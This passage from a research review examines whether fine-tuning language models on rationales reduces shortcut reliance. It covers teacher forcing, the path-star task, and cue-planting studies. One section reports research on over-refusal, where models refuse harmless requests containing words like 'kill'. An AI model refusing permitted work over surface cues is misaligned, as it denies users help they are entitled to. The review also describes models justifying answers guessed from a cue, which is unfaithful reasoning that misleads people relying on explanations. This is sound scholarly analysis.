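Suppose also that the model writes reasons for a given fault as well as any model could. Its only extra loss is then the average of $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, compared with a model that works out the fault from the evidence. This is 0.199 nats, the same loss that remained on the labels when the model relied on frost. Suppose the rationales are 100 tokens long and even a perfect model would have a loss of 0.5 nats per token because wording varies. The total is then 50.2 nats instead of 50, a 0.4% difference that a developer watching the training loss would barely notice.

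Low loss on rationales therefore does not prove that the model has stopped using the shortcut. The model can avoid the 3.47 nats of loss on the five findings by copying the findings from the note, without using them to choose the fault.

The order of the text affects how likely the model is to learn this solution. If a rationale describes the engine and the fuel gauge before it names a fault, the model can base its conclusion on what it has just written. If the rationale opens with "The battery is flat", the model has to choose the fault before it writes down any evidence. Many rationales fall in between. For example, one that begins with the battery terminals and never mentions the fuel gauge more or less reveals its conclusion before stating it.

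In a related result, Kim and Suzuki showed that a model can improve at intermediate steps without improving at the final answer. In one run, the transformer had to build on its own intermediate results during training, although the researchers still compared each step with the correct one. The loss on the steps fell considerably, but the final answers never became informative. This was not post-hoc rationalisation, because the model had no cue to exploit, and the researchers attribute the failure to accumulating errors.

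### When the correct steps give the next one away

During supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, but at test time it continues its own text. Researchers call this training practice teacher forcing, though it involves no separate teacher model.

This change does not necessarily do much harm. Wies and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong final answer at test time is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step when the model is given the correct earlier steps. For 31 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each, that is at most 3.1%. The harm can be greater if teacher forcing prevents the model from learning one of the steps at all.

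Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding task where this happens. Each graph has several arms that lead out from a start node and never branch or meet. The model sees a shuffled list of connections, the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from start to goal. For example, if the arms are 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8 and the goal is 8, the correct output is 7, 5, 1, 8.

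| Correct path so far | Next node | How the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace the path back from 8 to 1 to 5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | Look up which node follows 5 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | Look up which node follows 1 |

Only the first choice requires the model to consider the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call looking up the later nodes a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from his trainer. Once the model has learned to look up these nodes, predicting them no longer helps it learn how to choose the arm. It has to learn the whole backward search from a single token, and an almost correct search earns no credit, much as with parity.

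They trained several models on 200,000 graphs, each with the correct path. The table shows results for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model with about 774 million parameters, on new graphs with four nodes in each arm.

| Arms | Random choice of arm | Path written forwards | Path written backwards | Forwards, with earlier nodes hidden in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
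| 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |

The model trained on forward paths got the training graphs right but did no better than chance on new graphs of the same kind. To check for this shortcut, the researchers inserted a random first node and let the model continue. It followed that arm to its end more than 99% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal. Its failures on new graphs therefore come from choosing the wrong first node, not from small errors building up along the path.

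Hiding the earlier nodes during training removed the shortcut, and GPT-2 Large then learned to find the right arm. But this method failed completely on graphs with much longer arms or with 20 arms, and the smaller models rarely learned from it. Writing the path backwards worked more reliably. From the goal, each node leads to only one next node, so the model never has to choose between arms.

The backward paths also explain why correct steps help with parity but hurt here. Each parity step comes after the results it depends on, whereas the first node in a forward path depends on nodes that come later. Bachmann and Nagarajan also point out that choosing the first node takes a chain of reasoning that the training text does not provide beforehand.

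Putting the rationale before the final answer does not help if the rationale itself begins with the answer, as in "The battery is flat. The engine turned slowly and the lights were dim." During training, the model can predict much of the second sentence from the first, so only the word "battery" tests whether it can diagnose the fault. If the frost already predicts that word 95% of the time, training does little to make the model learn anything else. At test time, the model may pick the wrong fault from the frost and then justify it coherently.

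Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments show that correct intermediate text can hide the hard part of a problem from a model, but how often real rationales do this is uncertain. Frydenlund shows in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that models can learn the path task with teacher forcing in other settings. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), he attributes the failure to excess supervision and gives several ways for standard language models to solve the task. According to an *FAQ* on Nagarajan's website, the striking failure requires paths that don't branch, and language does branch. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

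### Predictions that experiments can check

A model that reasons from the evidence and one that justifies a guess based on the cue should react differently to three changes.

| Change | Model that reasons from the evidence | Model that justifies a guess based on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Add frost to the note of a car with an empty tank | Still says "empty tank" | Switches to "flat battery" and finds reasons for it |
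| Change the evidence and leave the frost as it was | Changes its answer | Keeps its answer and adapts the reasons |
| Supply a correct opening for the rationale | Gains little, because it was usually right already | May recover, as the path-finding models did when given the right first node |

Researchers can also replace the rationale with one for a different fault just before the model answers. If the answer stays the same, the rationale probably had little influence on it. If the answer changes, the model does use the text, but it may be following it without checking whether it is right, as the path-finding models did when they followed the wrong arm.

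The theory also predicts which training sets will work best. Rationales that state the evidence before the conclusion should protect against the cue better than those that open with the conclusion. Rationales about the particular case should work better than generic ones that would fit any car with the same fault. When the student lacks the relevant knowledge, a stronger writer's rationales should help more than its own. If a model that gives its label first also becomes more resistant to the cue, the training must have changed how it processes the question.

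## Do models trained on rationales rely less on misleading cues?

Training on rationales can make a model rely less on a misleading cue, but the clearest gains come from a 175-billion-parameter model whose training data contained a cue that always matched the correct answer. Small models gained less, and when they had plenty of ordinary training data, rationales often made them rely on cues more.

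Researchers have tested this in two main ways. One is to test the model on questions from an existing dataset where the dataset's word cues point to the wrong answer. The other is to plant a cue by building a training set in which an irrelevant feature predicts the answer, then test the model on data where that feature doesn't predict it.

### Word cues that a dataset already contains

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, took the first approach. They trained two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, ranging from 140 to 774 million parameters. The tasks were CommonsenseQA and natural language inference, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

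People wrote the rationales to explain answers they already knew. In one pair of sentences, a couple play in the tide with their son and a family sits down to dinner, and the rationale for "contradiction" is that the family can't do both at once. Ross and colleagues placed each rationale after the label because earlier work had found that fine-tuned models were more accurate with this order. They also kept a copy of every example with the label alone. They used 1,000 to 100,000 examples for natural language inference and 1,000 to 7,598 for CommonsenseQA, and repeated each experiment with five or ten random seeds, for a total of more than 700 models.

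For inference, they used two challenge sets that other researchers had designed to catch shortcuts. HANS tests whether a model relies on surface features such as shared words. In ordinary inference data, the second sentence usually follows from the first if the two share most of their words. HANS includes pairs for which this is false, like "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog". A model that always relies on word overlap scores 50%. CAD contains examples that people edited to change the correct label, so a model that ignores the edit gives the old answer.

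The researchers also divided the ordinary test questions into "easy" and "hard" subsets. They first listed every word with a statistically significant link to a label in the training data. In the inference data, for example, "sleeping" and "nobody" tend to appear in contradictions. A test pair is easy if all its cues point to the right label, and hard if they all point to a wrong one. The pair "A man naps on a bench" and "A man is sleeping" would be hard if "sleeping" were its only cue, because the second sentence follows from the first. A model that scores much better on the easy pairs than on the hard ones is probably using the cues.

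The table shows results for four of the models after training on 1,000 inference examples. Each cell gives the accuracy after label-only training, then the change in percentage points from adding rationales.

| Model | Ordinary test | CAD | HANS | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 75.4% (+0.2) | 57.9% (+1.0) | 51.3% (+1.0) | 56.9% (+1.4) |
| GPT-2 medium | 66.4% (+1.1) | 48.8% (+0.8) | 52.7% (+1.4) | 47.6% (+3.6) |
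| BART-large | 84.6% (+1.1) | 71.2% (+1.8) | 50.2% (+0.4) | 73.8% (+2.0) |
| T5-large | 84.0% (+0.3) | 71.1% (+0.6) | 51.5% (−1.1) | 75.5% (−0.4) |

Most of these changes are small, and some are within the noise. GPT-2 medium's gain of 3.6 points on the hard subset has a standard error of 2.2, and the subset contains only 333 pairs. The HANS scores are close to what a model would get by always relying on word overlap, and training on rationales barely changed them. BART-large's gain on CAD is more convincing, with a standard error of 0.3. BART-large gives its label before its rationale, so training on rationales must have slightly changed how it processes the question, although its ordinary accuracy also rose by about a point.

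With more training data, the benefit tended to disappear or reverse. Rationales lowered most models' accuracy on the hard subset and widened the gap between easy and hard pairs. They also lowered accuracy on pairs that an earlier classifier had misclassified when given only the second sentence. BART-large did not show this decline. Rationales made T5-large rely somewhat less on word cues when it was trained on 5,000 examples or more, but they lowered both T5 models' scores on HANS at every data size.

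Within each family, the larger model usually gained more from rationales or lost less. Size did not predict the effect across families, which differ in how they were first trained.

The results on CommonsenseQA were even more mixed. Rationales generally helped the large BART and GPT-2 models, while they tended to hurt the other models trained on all 7,598 questions. But CommonsenseQA was a weak test of resistance to cues. The researchers found only 43 cues in it, compared with 3,496 in the inference data. The strongest had a z-score of 3.5, compared with 140 for word overlap in the inference data. Some of the 43 may not be real cues, because about one word in 44 would pass the researchers' threshold, a z-score of 2, by chance.

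Ross and colleagues also checked how closely the inference tests agreed with one another. Across all the experiments, changes on the hard subset correlated with changes on CAD and HANS at about 0.45 or more, but changes on CAD and HANS correlated with each other at only 0.27. A study that reports only one challenge set can therefore mislead readers about how much a model depends on cues in general.

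### Rationales that rule out the alternatives

Diagnosis involves ruling out alternatives, so one might expect rationales that do this to work especially well. CommonsenseQA has three kinds of human rationales, which explain why the right option is right (positive), why the others are wrong (negative), or both (combined). For a question about where to get a dog, the positive rationale is that pet stores sell animals. The negative rationale gives a reason against each of the other options, such as that a rug is a floor covering.

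Ross and colleagues trained four models on 1,000 questions with each kind of rationale (positive, negative and combined). On the hard subset, positive rationales raised BART-large's accuracy by 2.2 points, while combined ones lowered it by 1.7 and negative ones by 3.7. Shortening the longer rationales did not remove their disadvantage in overall accuracy. The researchers suggest that positive rationales help because they stay closer to the topic of the right answer.

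The other models don't fully fit this pattern. GPT-2 medium did best with combined rationales, which raised its accuracy on the hard subset by 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 for positive ones. T5-large gained about equally from both. Purely negative rationales came last for all four models. That is weak evidence against teaching a model to rule out alternatives, because saying that a rug is not a pet shop takes little reasoning. In a real diagnosis, the alternatives are plausible, and telling them apart takes evidence.

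### Planting a cue

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) chose the misleading cues. They used four tasks, each with two possible answers: judging whether a claim is true, whether one sentence follows from another, which of two sentences makes more sense, and whether a social media post is offensive.

They planted each cue by choosing which examples to train on, without changing any text. To make long posts look offensive, for instance, they would choose 500 offensive posts of above-average length and 500 inoffensive posts of below-average length. Length then predicts the label perfectly in the training set. They did not select the test set this way, so a model that relies on length does badly on it. The other cues were a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and which of two groups a separate language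 model had sorted the text into. The last cue is hard for a person to notice.

The label-only models learned to give just the answer, while the others learned from human-written rationales to write a rationale first. The table shows accuracy for Davinci, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, averaged over the four cues.

| Task | Label-only, no cue | Label-only, planted cue | Rationale-first, no cue | Rationale-first, planted cue |
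|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensible sentence | 97.0% | 91.9% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| True or false claim | 84.2% | 69.1% | 85.0% | 79.1% |
| Inference | 91.6% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| Offensive post | 79.0% | 67.9% | 75.0% | 70.4% |

On inference, the planted cue lowered the label-only model's accuracy by about 20 points and the rationale-first model's by about 5. On the task of choosing the more sensible sentence, rationales made almost no difference, probably because the label-only model hardly used the cue. The researchers measured cue use by the correlation between a model's answers and the cue, where 1 means that the model always follows the cue. The label-only model's correlation averaged 0.470 in the cases where rationales raised accuracy and 0.128 in the cases where they lowered it.

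Rationales have close to their best possible chance of helping when a cue matches the label in every training example, because the labels then contain no exceptions that could teach the model to use anything else.

Even so, rationales sometimes failed against a perfect cue. In the paper's opening illustration, GPT-3 learns to label posts that mention a username as offensive, and training with rationales corrects this. Over the whole test set, rationales barely reduced the correlation between the cue and the model's answers, which was 0.991 after label-only training and 0.915 after rationale-first training, and accuracy fell from 42.6% to 38.3%. But on inference, where the planted cue was words for women and girls, rationales reduced the correlation from 0.684 to 0.080 and raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%.

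Ludan and colleagues suggest that the username cue is unusually easy to learn because the model only has to detect an "@" sign, but words such as "woman" are also easy to detect. The form of the rationales may also matter. In the paper's examples, the rationale for an offensive post starts with what the post implies, and the one for a harmless post says that it implies nothing offensive, so the first few words reveal the answer. A model can generate those words based on the "@" sign and then write the rest of the rationale to match.

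### How small models did with planted cues

The researchers repeated the experiment with six smaller models. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four tasks and the same four cues, rounded to whole percentages. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Parameters | Label-only, no cue | Label-only, planted cue | Rationale-first, no cue | Rationale-first, planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
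| BART-base | 0.1 billion | 69% | 55% | 48% | 49% |
| T5-base | 0.2 billion | 72% | 62% | 53% | 50% |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 79% | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | 80% | 56% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | 83% | 59% | 77% | 64% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | 86% | 65% | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 88% | 75% | 86% | 81% |

A smaller drop in accuracy does not always mean that a model relies less on the cue, as the results for the two smallest models show. The cue lowered BART-base's accuracy by about 13 points after label-only training and not at all after rationale-first training. But after rationale-first training, the model did no better than guessing even without a cue, so its accuracy had no room to fall. The correlation with the cue has the same weakness, because a model that answers at random does not follow the cue either.

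Rationales raised Babbage's accuracy by about 5 points when the training data contained a perfect cue, but lowered it by about 6 points when the data had no such cue. A developer who doesn't know whether a dataset contains a strong cue therefore can't assume rationales are worth adding. Even with rationales, Babbage kept using the cue. The correlation between its answers and the cue fell from 0.68 to 0.51, while Davinci's fell from 0.38 to 0.17.

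Ludan and colleagues think small models do worse because they write poor rationales, which then lead to wrong answers. They also point out that a small model has to divide its training between two goals. Both explanations fit the results, but the experiment does not distinguish between them.

### When the cue is not perfect

Real cues are rarely right every time, so Ludan and colleagues tested cues of varying reliability. They trained Davinci on inference data in which the grouping of texts predicted the label, with a correlation between 0.2 and 1. If the labels are equally common, such a cue is right for 60% to 100% of the examples.

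| How often the cue is right in training | Label-only, 1,000 examples | Rationale-first, 1,000 examples | Label-only, 4,000 examples | Rationale-first, 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 91.4% | 86.8% | 94.4% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 85.8% | 82.8% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| 90% | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 89.8% |
| 95% | 81.0% | 86.8% | 83.2% | 91.0% |
| 100% | 61.4% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 87.6% |

Rationales started to help when the cue was right for about 90% of the examples. In the invented garage, frost is right 95% of the time, which would be just enough for rationales to raise the accuracy of a model the size of Davinci by several points. The exact threshold is uncertain because results vary a lot between runs. The paper reports the experiment with a perfect cue and 1,000 examples in two places, and the label-only model scored 61.4% in one and 70.6% in the other. Rationales raised accuracy by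 about 18 points both times, so the benefit at 100% is reliable, but the differences of 1 to 3 points at 80% and 90% could easily be due to chance.

### Rationales that GPT-3 wrote for itself

On two of the tasks, Ludan and colleagues also trained Davinci on rationales it had written itself instead of ones written by people. They started with ten examples with human rationales, showed Davinci a new example with its correct label, and asked for an explanation. They added each new explanation to the pool of examples for later prompts and repeated the process until every training example had a rationale.

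This resembles the step in STaR where the model is shown the answer, except that Davinci saw the answer to every question and no filter removed bad rationales. Compared with label-only training, self-generated rationales raised accuracy with planted cues by 8.3 points on true-or-false claims and 10.1 points on inference. Human rationales raised it by 10.0 and 13.1 points. But on the claims, self-generated rationales reduced the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue slightly more than human ones did.

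A model can therefore become more resistant to a cue by training on rationales it wrote with the answer visible. Davinci had presumably learned from general text how claims relate to facts, and writing the rationales turned this knowledge into training data. But Davinci is far above the size limit for a small model, and the researchers did not repeat this experiment with the smaller models. They also found that rationales taken from other examples with the same label gave part of the benefit, so the reasoning in the rationales can't account for all of it.

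### Why the two studies disagree

Ross and colleagues warn that training on rationales can make models rely more on misleading cues, while Ludan and colleagues recommend it as a general way to reduce that reliance. The studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Ross and colleagues | Ludan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the trained models | 140 to 774 million parameters | About 0.1 to 175 billion parameters |
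| Cues | Many natural ones, each right only some of the time | One planted cue, always right in the main tests |
| Training examples | 1,000 to 100,000 | 1,000, or 4,000 in a few tests |
| Order | Label, then rationale | Rationale, then label |
| Writers of the rationales | People | People, and Davinci in one test |

Model size explains much of the conflict between the two studies. In both, larger models usually benefited more, and neither study found a reliable benefit below a billion parameters. The optimistic conclusion is based mainly on models that Ross and colleagues did not test.

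The two studies at first seem to conflict even more when the amount of data is considered, because more data turned the effect of rationales negative in one and strengthened the benefit in the other. On the two tasks where Davinci had benefited least, rationales lowered accuracy by about 1 point with 1,000 examples and raised it by 8.4 points with 4,000.

The strength of the cue probably explains this. A larger set of natural data contains more exceptions to each cue, so label-only training gradually teaches the model to look at the evidence. A perfect cue has no exceptions, so more data only gives the model more practice in using it. Davinci's results fit this account. With a perfect cue, 3,000 additional examples increased the benefit of rationales from 18 to 29 points. With a cue that was right 60% of the time, rationales lowered performance by 4.6 points at either data size. The difference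 between inference and CommonsenseQA in Ross and colleagues' experiments also fits, since rationales had less consistent effects where the cues were few and weak. But no one has varied cue strength and data size together in small models, so this remains a hypothesis.

The order of label and rationale seems to matter most for the smallest models. Both studies trained BART-base on 1,000 inference examples without a planted cue. Ross and colleagues put the label first, and adding rationales raised accuracy from 75.4% to 75.6%. When Ludan and colleagues put the rationale first, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 46.2%. Their label-only accuracy was higher because their version of the task has only two labels. Order is a likely cause of the collapse, because a model that writes its label first doesn't base that label on its own poor rationale. Hsieh and colleagues found a similar but much smaller penalty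 for rationale-first training in a 220-million-parameter model. However, the two BART-base studies also differed in how they trained the model. Ross and colleagues kept the label-only copies of the examples, tuned the learning rate and trained for up to 50 passes through the data, while Ludan and colleagues trained for four passes.

Label-first training thus keeps a very small model's bad rationales from affecting its answer, but it also prevents the model from basing its answer on evidence it has just written down. This could be why the gains in the label-first study were modest. A direct test would be to train the same model label-first and rationale-first on data with the same planted cue.

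People wrote the rationales in the main experiments of both training studies, so who wrote them can't explain why the studies disagree, though it can still matter. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) put eight worked examples in a model's prompt and did no training. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 71.0% on HANS without rationales, 64.3% with human rationales and 77.4% with rationales from ChatGPT, which had seen the answers and a few human rationales to imitate. Mistral, also a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 54.0% without rationales, 56.0% with human ones and 58.2% with ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT had no human rationales to imitate, Mistral scored lower with ChatGPT's rationales than with none. The human rationales in these prompts came from the same inference dataset that both training studies used,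 so that dataset's rationales may not be the best ones to learn from.

### Misleading sentences added at test time

*Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) studied a different kind of rationale. Its models select parts of the input as the rationale, then predict the answer from those parts alone. If the first stage leaves out a misleading sentence, that sentence cannot affect the answer. The models were built from BERT, a language model with at most a few hundred million parameters, and their basic versions learned what to select without human rationales.

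The misleading sentences appeared only at test time. For example, the researchers added "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review. The score of an ordinary model that read the whole review fell from 93.8% to 59.5%, while that of a model that selected a rationale first fell from 95.4% to 89.7%. But on hotel reviews, the ordinary model lost only 20 points, while the two that selected rationales lost 35 and 43. One of them nearly always selected the added adjective when it was "dirty" or "clean", words that matter when judging a hotel's cleanliness.

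Training the first stage to select the same sentences as people did not help the models resist misleading sentences. On three tasks, models with and without this supervision had accuracies within about a point of each other when the misleading sentences were present. The supervised models lost 3 to 9 points more, but they had started from a higher accuracy. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) likewise reports that human rationales did not protect such models' explanations from attack.

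These results apply only indirectly to written rationales. A model that selects part of its input loses access to the rest, whereas a language model that writes a rationale still has access to the whole question when it answers. Ignoring a misleading cue should therefore be easier for the selecting models, but even they often failed to do it.

### Few recent tests

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to plant a cue and compare label-only training with training on written rationales. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of planted cues from 10% to 90%, but compared supervised fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences between responses. Models often did worse with stronger cues, and no method was best on every task.

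*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports that explanations helped models trained on data with strong misleading cues. It used a purpose-built training method, so the result doesn't show what ordinary fine-tuning on rationales would do. Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, argue that rationales can also cause models to rely on misleading cues, because a small model may learn to connect the question directly with the answer if a larger model's rationales don't support their answers.

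The evidence on planted cues therefore comes mostly from old models. Ada and Babbage were the only GPT-3 models below 10 billion parameters, and current models of that size write far better rationales. If poor rationales were the main reason for the accuracy penalty, the penalty should now be smaller. The most direct test would be to plant a cue and train a current small model on rationales it wrote itself.

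### Alarming words in harmless requests

Research on refusals comes closest to that experiment. Language models trained to refuse harmful requests often learn to refuse harmless ones that contain an alarming word. For example, a model asked how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a program, may reply that it can't help with illegal activities. The model is responding to a misleading cue, the word "kill", instead of the evidence, which is what the user wants to do.

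In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, nine of them below 10 billion. The training set had 1,800 ordinary requests with answers and 200 harmful requests with a standard refusal. Alarming words would mostly have appeared in the harmful requests, so a model could learn to refuse any request containing one. The rationale versions added a short reflection before each refusal and left the ordinary answers unchanged.

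Either GPT-4 or the model itself wrote the reflections. GPT-4 saw both the request and the refusal, so it knew the answer when it wrote. Models that wrote their own reflections saw five examples, each explaining what a harmless instruction was asking for, and then the request without the refusal. Their reflections would therefore mostly restate the request and give little argument for refusing it.

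The researchers tested the models on harmless requests with alarming words and on harmful requests, since a model that simply stopped refusing would do well on the first set and badly on the second. Both kinds of reflection reduced false refusals, and GPT-4's worked better. Larger models in the same family also improved more. Llama-2-70B, which is well above the size limit for a small model, answered 64% of the harmless requests after training on refusals alone and 96% after training with GPT-4's reflections. It still refused almost every harmful request.

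After training on refusals alone, Gemma-2-9B, a small model, complied with 4% of the harmful requests in one test set and 7% in another. When the training also included reflections the model had written itself, these figures rose to 7% and 10%. With reflections written by GPT-4, they were 5% and 3%. The differences are small, but they suggest that the self-generated reflections made the model a little more willing to comply with any request.

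The training may have brought out an ability the models already had. Si and colleagues asked chat models, without any further training, to explain a request before answering it. The rate of answering harmless requests rose from 84% to 94% for Llama-2-7B and from 52% to 68% for the first 7-billion-parameter Gemma. Neither model answered noticeably more harmful requests. Once a model has written that the user wants to stop a program, it can base its reply on that description as well as on the word "kill".

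To test how much alarming words influenced refusals, the researchers replaced words such as "kill" with neutral ones such as "love" in five harmless requests. The swap affected refusals less in models trained with reflections, which suggests that those models relied less on the alarming word. Five requests are too few to show how general the effect is. The researchers also added reflections to varying shares of the refusals in Llama-2-7B's training data. The model refused fewer harmless requests as that share rose. When half of the refusals had reflections, it answered the question about the Python process by advising against killing it, and then suggested restarting the computer.

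## Is it the reasoning in a rationale that helps the student?

Training on rationales can raise a student's accuracy even when the rationales contain no usable reasoning, so a gain in accuracy does not show that the student has learned the logic. Researchers have tested this by scrambling the words in rationales before training, swapping in rationales for other problems or inserting false steps, then measuring how much of the gain remains. The result depends on the task, the student's prior knowledge and whether the student answers before or after writing the rationale. None of these experiments planted a misleading cue, so they test where the gain in accuracy comes from but not whether the student resists shortcuts.

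### Scrambled rationales for commonsense questions

Wadhwa and colleagues fine-tuned three student models: GPT-2 (about 1.5 billion parameters), Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion) and Gemma-2B. Mistral-7B wrote the rationales, given the correct answer to each question. The students were trained on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and QuaRel (simple comparisons, such as whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can probably pitch a baseball faster). The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

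| Training text | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 63.11% | 67.77% | 68.53% |
| Rationale, then label | 67.20% | 70.83% | 70.61% |
| Label, then rationale | 70.92% | 72.56% | 72.64% |
| Scrambled rationale, then label | 34.56% | 19.37% | 25.80% |
| Label, then scrambled rationale | 69.56% | 72.19% | 71.13% |
| Label, then 15 key words from the rationale | 71.30% | 74.82% | 73.85% |
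| Label, then 15 words similar to the answer | 63.81% | 67.94% | 69.10% |

Rationales helped whether they came before or after the label, but every student did best on all three tasks with the label first. With that order, scrambling the words of the rationale lowered scores by at most 3 points for any student on any task, and every student still did better than with labels alone.

Scrambling the words of a rationale removes its argument but keeps its vocabulary. In the invented garage, "the tank is empty and the battery is not flat" contains the same words as "the battery is flat and the tank is not empty", so the two cannot be told apart once scrambled. A student that learns equally well from either scrambled sentence cannot be learning how the evidence rules out a fault.

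### How much of the text the students needed

Wadhwa and colleagues also replaced random words in the rationales with a blank marker. When the label came before the rationale, the students kept some of their gain until more than 60% of the words were replaced. The researchers then used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a model's output, to select the 15 tokens in each rationale that contributed most to the label. The average rationale had 36 tokens. For the baseball question, the selected tokens included "strength", "throw" and "faster". Training on these tokens worked about as well as training on full rationales, even when the tokens were in random order.

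Words chosen by integrated gradients helped the student more than words chosen by people. On QuaRel, GPT-2 scored 59.1% with labels alone, 67.1% with words that crowdworkers considered necessary and 71.3% with the words chosen by integrated gradients. Words that merely resembled the answer gave almost no benefit on any task. The useful words seem to be those that connect the question to its answer.

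When the label comes first, the text after it may work as extra hints about what is relevant. If "gauge" and "fuel" keep appearing after "empty tank", the training strengthens the link between those words and the fault, and the student may pay more attention to the gauge when it reads a new note. The researchers found some evidence of such a change inside GPT-2, which has 48 layers. They took questions that GPT-2 answered correctly after each of the three kinds of training and estimated the probability of the right label at each layer. After label-first training, the probability passed 60% by layer 32 in 80% of cases. Reaching the same point took until layer 39 after rationale-first training and layer 44 after training on labels alone.

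Commonsense questions are especially suited to learning from hints. A student that connects bodybuilders with strength, and strength with fast throwing, has most of what it needs to answer the baseball question. But a diagnosis often depends on knowing which finding rules out which fault, and a list of relevant words doesn't include that information.

### When the answer comes after the rationale

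Coherence did matter when the students wrote the rationale before the answer. Scrambling the rationales cut GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 67.20% to 34.56%, and the other two students fell to roughly 20%, which is chance level. Masking words had a similar effect, and with 60% of them masked, the students did worse than with labels alone. This fits Ludan and colleagues' explanation that a small model's poor rationales make its answers worse, and it is the best evidence against the view that rationales help only through the individual words they contain.

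The size of the collapse overstates how much the reasoning helps, though. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50%, but after training on scrambled rationales GPT-2 scored 32.88% and Gemma-2B 20.52%. Students that score so far below chance are probably failing to give a usable answer. Wadhwa and colleagues saw something similar in the masking test, where students often wrote blank markers until they reached the length limit.

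The original rationales may not have contained much reasoning before the answer either. In every worked example the researchers showed Mistral-7B, the rationale opens with the answer, as in "The answer is B because". If most of the training rationales followed this pattern, a rationale-first student picked its option within a few words and copied it at the end. Scrambling would then have moved the option to an unpredictable place in the text. The students clearly needed a readable rationale, but the test does not separate the benefit of the argument from the benefit of having the answer letter in a predictable place.

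A model does some computation for every token it processes, so the researchers also tested whether any extra text before the answer would help by putting a fixed number of meaningless placeholder tokens before the label. This raised GPT-2's accuracy, but the benefit levelled off at about 11 tokens, later declined, and never matched the benefit of real rationales. Extra computation can therefore explain only part of the gain from rationales.

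### Mazes with the wrong directions

Puzzles allow a stricter test because a program can write a correct trace (a record of the steps to a solution) and check every step that a student writes. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly extends the path with the lowest sum of steps taken and estimated distance to the goal. Each trace lists the squares that A* considered and the values it calculated for them, followed by the path through the maze.

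The researchers trained a model with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. In one version of the data, they paired each maze with its own correct path but a different maze's trace. In an appendix, they repeat the comparison with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, on 50,000 mazes with traces written in ordinary sentences. The table shows how often each model found a valid path.

| Model | Test mazes | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
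|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million parameters, from scratch | Same kind as in training | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| | Long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| | Caves with loops | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | Same kind as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| | Long corridors | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| | Caves with loops | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

A model trained from scratch on traces about the wrong maze did as well as one trained on correct traces. It never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, yet it solved most mazes of the kind it had trained on. When the researchers trained on cave-like mazes instead, the model trained on wrong-maze traces solved 89.1% of mazes of that kind, against 56.2% for the one trained on correct traces. The advantage held when they repeated the training from a different random starting point.

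Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen3-8B results as largely consistent with this, but the most important comparison is evidence against it. Swapped traces gave Qwen3-8B no advantage over training on paths alone. Correct traces raised its accuracy on mazes with long corridors by 21 points, and whenever it solved one of these mazes, its trace was valid. Correct traces did not help in the caves, so the student had not learned a search method that works everywhere, but the content of the traces clearly affected its performance on the corridor mazes.

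The difference may be due to what the two models already knew. A model that starts from scratch has to learn what coordinates are and which squares adjoin each other. It can learn this from a trace of any maze, while a short path gives it much less practice. Qwen3-8B presumably knew these things already, and the researchers suspect that it had also seen maze problems before. It still had to learn how to search, which it could learn only from traces that match their mazes. Small students in practice are nearly always pretrained, so the Qwen3-8B result is the better guide to them, although it comes from an appendix experiment on one model.

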